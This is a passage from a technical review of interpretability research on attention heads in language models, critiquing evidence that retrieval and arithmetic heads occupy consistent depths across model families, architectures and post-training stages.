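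This supports the universality claim, since it suggests that heads at the same relative depth are similar in different models. But it also weakens some evidence for specialised heads. If depth predicts what a head is like, any two sets of heads at different depths will differ, including sets whose heads share no function.

A difference in behaviour between retrieval heads and arithmetic heads is informative only if it is larger than the difference between random heads from the same layers. If researchers drew 50 heads at random from layers 12 to 16 of a model and another 50 from layers 24 to 28, the two sets would probably differ in their outputs and attention patterns, and a classifier could learn to tell them apart. If the researchers had labelled the sets "retrieval" and "arithmetic", these differences would look like support for the labels.

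The map is also weaker evidence about heads' roles than Bali and colleagues suggest. Heads at the same depth read the same residual stream, so their outputs may vary between prompts in similar ways. Output size also varies with depth, and larger outputs produce larger distances. Either effect could group heads by depth even if their functions differ.

### Head numbers are arbitrary

Wu and colleagues compared copy-paste scores between models head by head. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, such as Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and below 0.1 between models from different families. The low correlation between families doesn't show that their retrieval heads sit at different depths.

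A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 9 of a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's output. A chat model keeps its base model's numbering because its training starts from the base model's weights. But if two models are each trained from scratch, there is no reason to expect head 3 of one to resemble head 3 of the other.

Suppose that two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads, with three retrieval heads in each of the 16 middle layers. Comparing the number of retrieval heads in each layer would show that the models have identical depth profiles. But if the numbering within layers is random, on average only 4.5 of the 48 retrieval heads will have the same layer and number in both models, and the head-by-head correlation will be about 0.05.

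The low correlations reported by Wu and colleagues make it unlikely that copy-paste heads occupy the same very narrow band of layers in every family. If both models had all 48 of their retrieval heads in the same four layers, 18 would coincide on average and the correlation would be about 0.34. The low correlations are still compatible with a broad band that all families share.

Five of the top eight query-focused heads that Tran and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B are in layer 14 or below, compared with none of the eight for Mistral-7B. This difference of 0.625 between the two shares is the largest at any layer cutoff. Two sets of eight heads drawn from the same distribution would differ by at least this much roughly once in eleven tries, so the lists don't show a clear difference in depth between the two models.

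Gema and colleagues plotted scores by layer for two models from different families, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. In both, the copy-paste and logit-contribution scores were highest mainly in late layers, although some heads in early and middle layers also had high copy-paste scores. The late-layer concentration in Gemma-3-27B remained when they used a tuned lens, which corrects for differences in how layers encode predictions. But the smaller Gemma-3-12B has high-scoring heads from the first layer to the last, so the distribution can differ even within a family.

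Measures can also disagree within a single model. Bayram identified retrieval heads with two versions of the copy-paste score, which produced two lists for each model. Of all the heads listed for Qwen2.5-7B, only 22 per cent were on both lists. For OLMo-2-7B, the figure was 47 per cent. A comparison that uses a different score for each model family could therefore find a large disagreement between families where there is none.

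### When heads share keys and values

Grouped-query attention complicates comparisons further. If *r* heads share each set of keys and values, head *i* computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With six heads per set, heads 0 to 5 use set 0 and heads 6 to 11 use set 1.

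Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which heads share them. The tasks were completing a sentence such as "John gave a mango to" with the right name, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts. The table shows how many ablations it took to do 80 per cent of the possible damage.

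| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts known to all models in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a function in far fewer heads. But a single ablation removes more in Qwen than in Pythia, because disabling a shared set of keys and values disables every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five highest-scoring heads for the name task are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one set. In Qwen2.5-7B, they are heads 1 to 5 of layer 0, which also share one set.

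Disabling the keys and values shared by a group of heads can make neighbouring heads look jointly specialised. If only one of six heads in a group matters, and disabling their shared keys and values lowers the score by 0.8, the method assigns each of the six a score of 0.8. A heatmap will then show six important heads, and a count of heads by layer will add six to that layer instead of one. Researchers can avoid this by removing each head's own output before the output projection.

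The counts in the table are therefore not directly comparable. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could silence as many as 36 heads, more than the 22 it took in Pythia-1.4B, so the advantage on repeated sequences may not be real. The gap on facts is too large to explain this way. However, in both of these Qwen models, the most damaging ablation for names and for facts was in layer 0, where damage affects almost any task. Venkatesh's controls came from other layers, so they can't show whether the chosen heads matter more than other heads in layer 0.

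The top head's depth wasn't consistent in these experiments either. For names, the top head was in layer 23 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B but in layer 0 of the two larger Qwen models. In the three Pythia models, it was in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32. Venkatesh describes this as a shift to deeper layers as models get larger, but as fractions of the total number of layers, these depths are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50. For facts, the top head in Pythia-6.9B was in layer 4 or layer 16, depending on which facts Venkatesh used.

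The two families also differ in training data and tokeniser, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing keys and values. Bayram used the same texts for every model, and the counts show no consistent effect of sharing on how common retrieval heads are. Retrieval heads made up 4.1 per cent of heads in LLaMA-2-7B and 8.5 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, which don't share keys and values, and 4.6 per cent in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 7.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, which do.

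Such percentages also depend on head width. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as models with more, narrower ones, so retrieval heads were a larger share of the total in the models with wider heads.

### Retrieval in models with few attention layers

Hybrid models use ordinary attention in only a few layers. Their other layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which they update with each token. The designers therefore decide which depths can have attention heads.

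Retrieval depends on the attention layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba models, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. Keeping 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues stopped nine heads in layers 47 and 59 from collecting information at the last token. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70 per cent. Zamba2 reuses two attention modules at several depths, and removing copies of the same head in different layers had similar effects. A head's role therefore seems to depend on its weights as well as its depth.

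Bick and colleagues recommend placing attention near the middle of a hybrid model because they found the gather and aggregate heads there in models of different kinds. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no ordinary attention, the equivalent components are in layers 35 and 36 of 64 (relative depths 0.55 and 0.56). The heads are at a similar relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B, in layers 16 and 17 of 32. Llamba-8B also has them in layers 16 and 17, but it was trained to imitate Llama, so it isn't an independent case.

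Cutting layers from the top finds the earliest layers that are sufficient, but it can miss later layers that perform the same function. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) used this method on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with attention in every fourth of its 32 layers. They then tested the layers around the one the method identified.

The model had to look up a word in a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood". Accuracy stayed at chance until the shortened model included layer 19, at a relative depth of 0.59. Attention layers 3, 7, 11 and 15 come earlier, so the architecture didn't force retrieval to start at layer 19.

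Layers 16 to 18 have no ordinary attention, but they determine what layer 19 retrieves. When Zeng and colleagues took the output of these layers at the last position of a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another, the model returned the value of the first key in 99 per cent of cases. A map of attention heads would show the lookup in layer 19 but not the layers that control it.

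Removing the contribution of layers 16 to 18 cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because attention layers 23 and 27 compensated. Retrieval in this model therefore has a clear starting point but is not confined to one depth. Zeng and colleagues found that it is spread over a longer chain of layers in larger Qwen3.5 models.

The same function can recur in a different architecture. Zeng and colleagues replaced the layers that direct the lookup in Granite-4.0-H models with those from Qwen3.5-9B, and retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92 and 94 per cent without changes to either model's weights. Only four of Granite's 40 layers are attention layers, so the lookup itself can happen in far fewer places.

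### After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training doesn't seem to move the layers that matter most for mathematics. Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layers within each model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were the same in every version and at all five levels of problem difficulty. These layers lie deeper in Qwen than in Llama.

Nepal and colleagues also clustered the tokens of a prompt by their internal states at each layer and measured how much the clusters resembled those in the first layer. The resemblance dropped sharply on mathematics in layers 13 to 18 of Llama and 20 to 25 of Qwen, which include the critical layers, but hardly changed on trivia questions. They call this analysis exploratory because it used a single long prompt for each task.

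Retrieval heads also persist through further training. In *Head Dimension Matters*, three training runs of one design had an average of four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after further training. The later sets included all of the original heads, in the same layers and with the same head numbers. *Full Attention Strikes Back* likewise found largely the same layout of retrieval heads in a Qwen3 model for coding and one for reasoning.

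Some evidence points the other way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on single tasks, including arithmetic, and tracked which connections between components mattered. They measured the change with

$$CD = \sum_{e} \left| I_e^{\text{before}} - I_e^{\text{after}} \right|$$

where *I_e* is the effect of connection *e* on the output. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks, even on tasks that the model could already do well.

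This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on layers. If a connection from head 3 of layer 15 loses an effect of 0.4 and one from head 9 of the same layer gains 0.4, the distance is 0.8, but the depth hasn't changed. Fine-tuning could change which heads matter within a layer without changing how important the layer is. Chen and colleagues report the total change but not how far it moved between layers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

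In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found that after fine-tuning on written-out solutions, many new heads appeared in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Reinforcement learning added relatively few, and many of these dropped out as training went on. After distillation, about two thirds of the base model's important heads and all of its important MLP blocks remained active.

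It isn't clear that the new heads do mathematics. Park and colleagues found them by contrasting typical openings of an answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from the reasoning model and "To determine" from the base model, so some of the heads may matter for the answer's style rather than for solving the problem. Removing the new heads from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on AIME24 from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one question out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.
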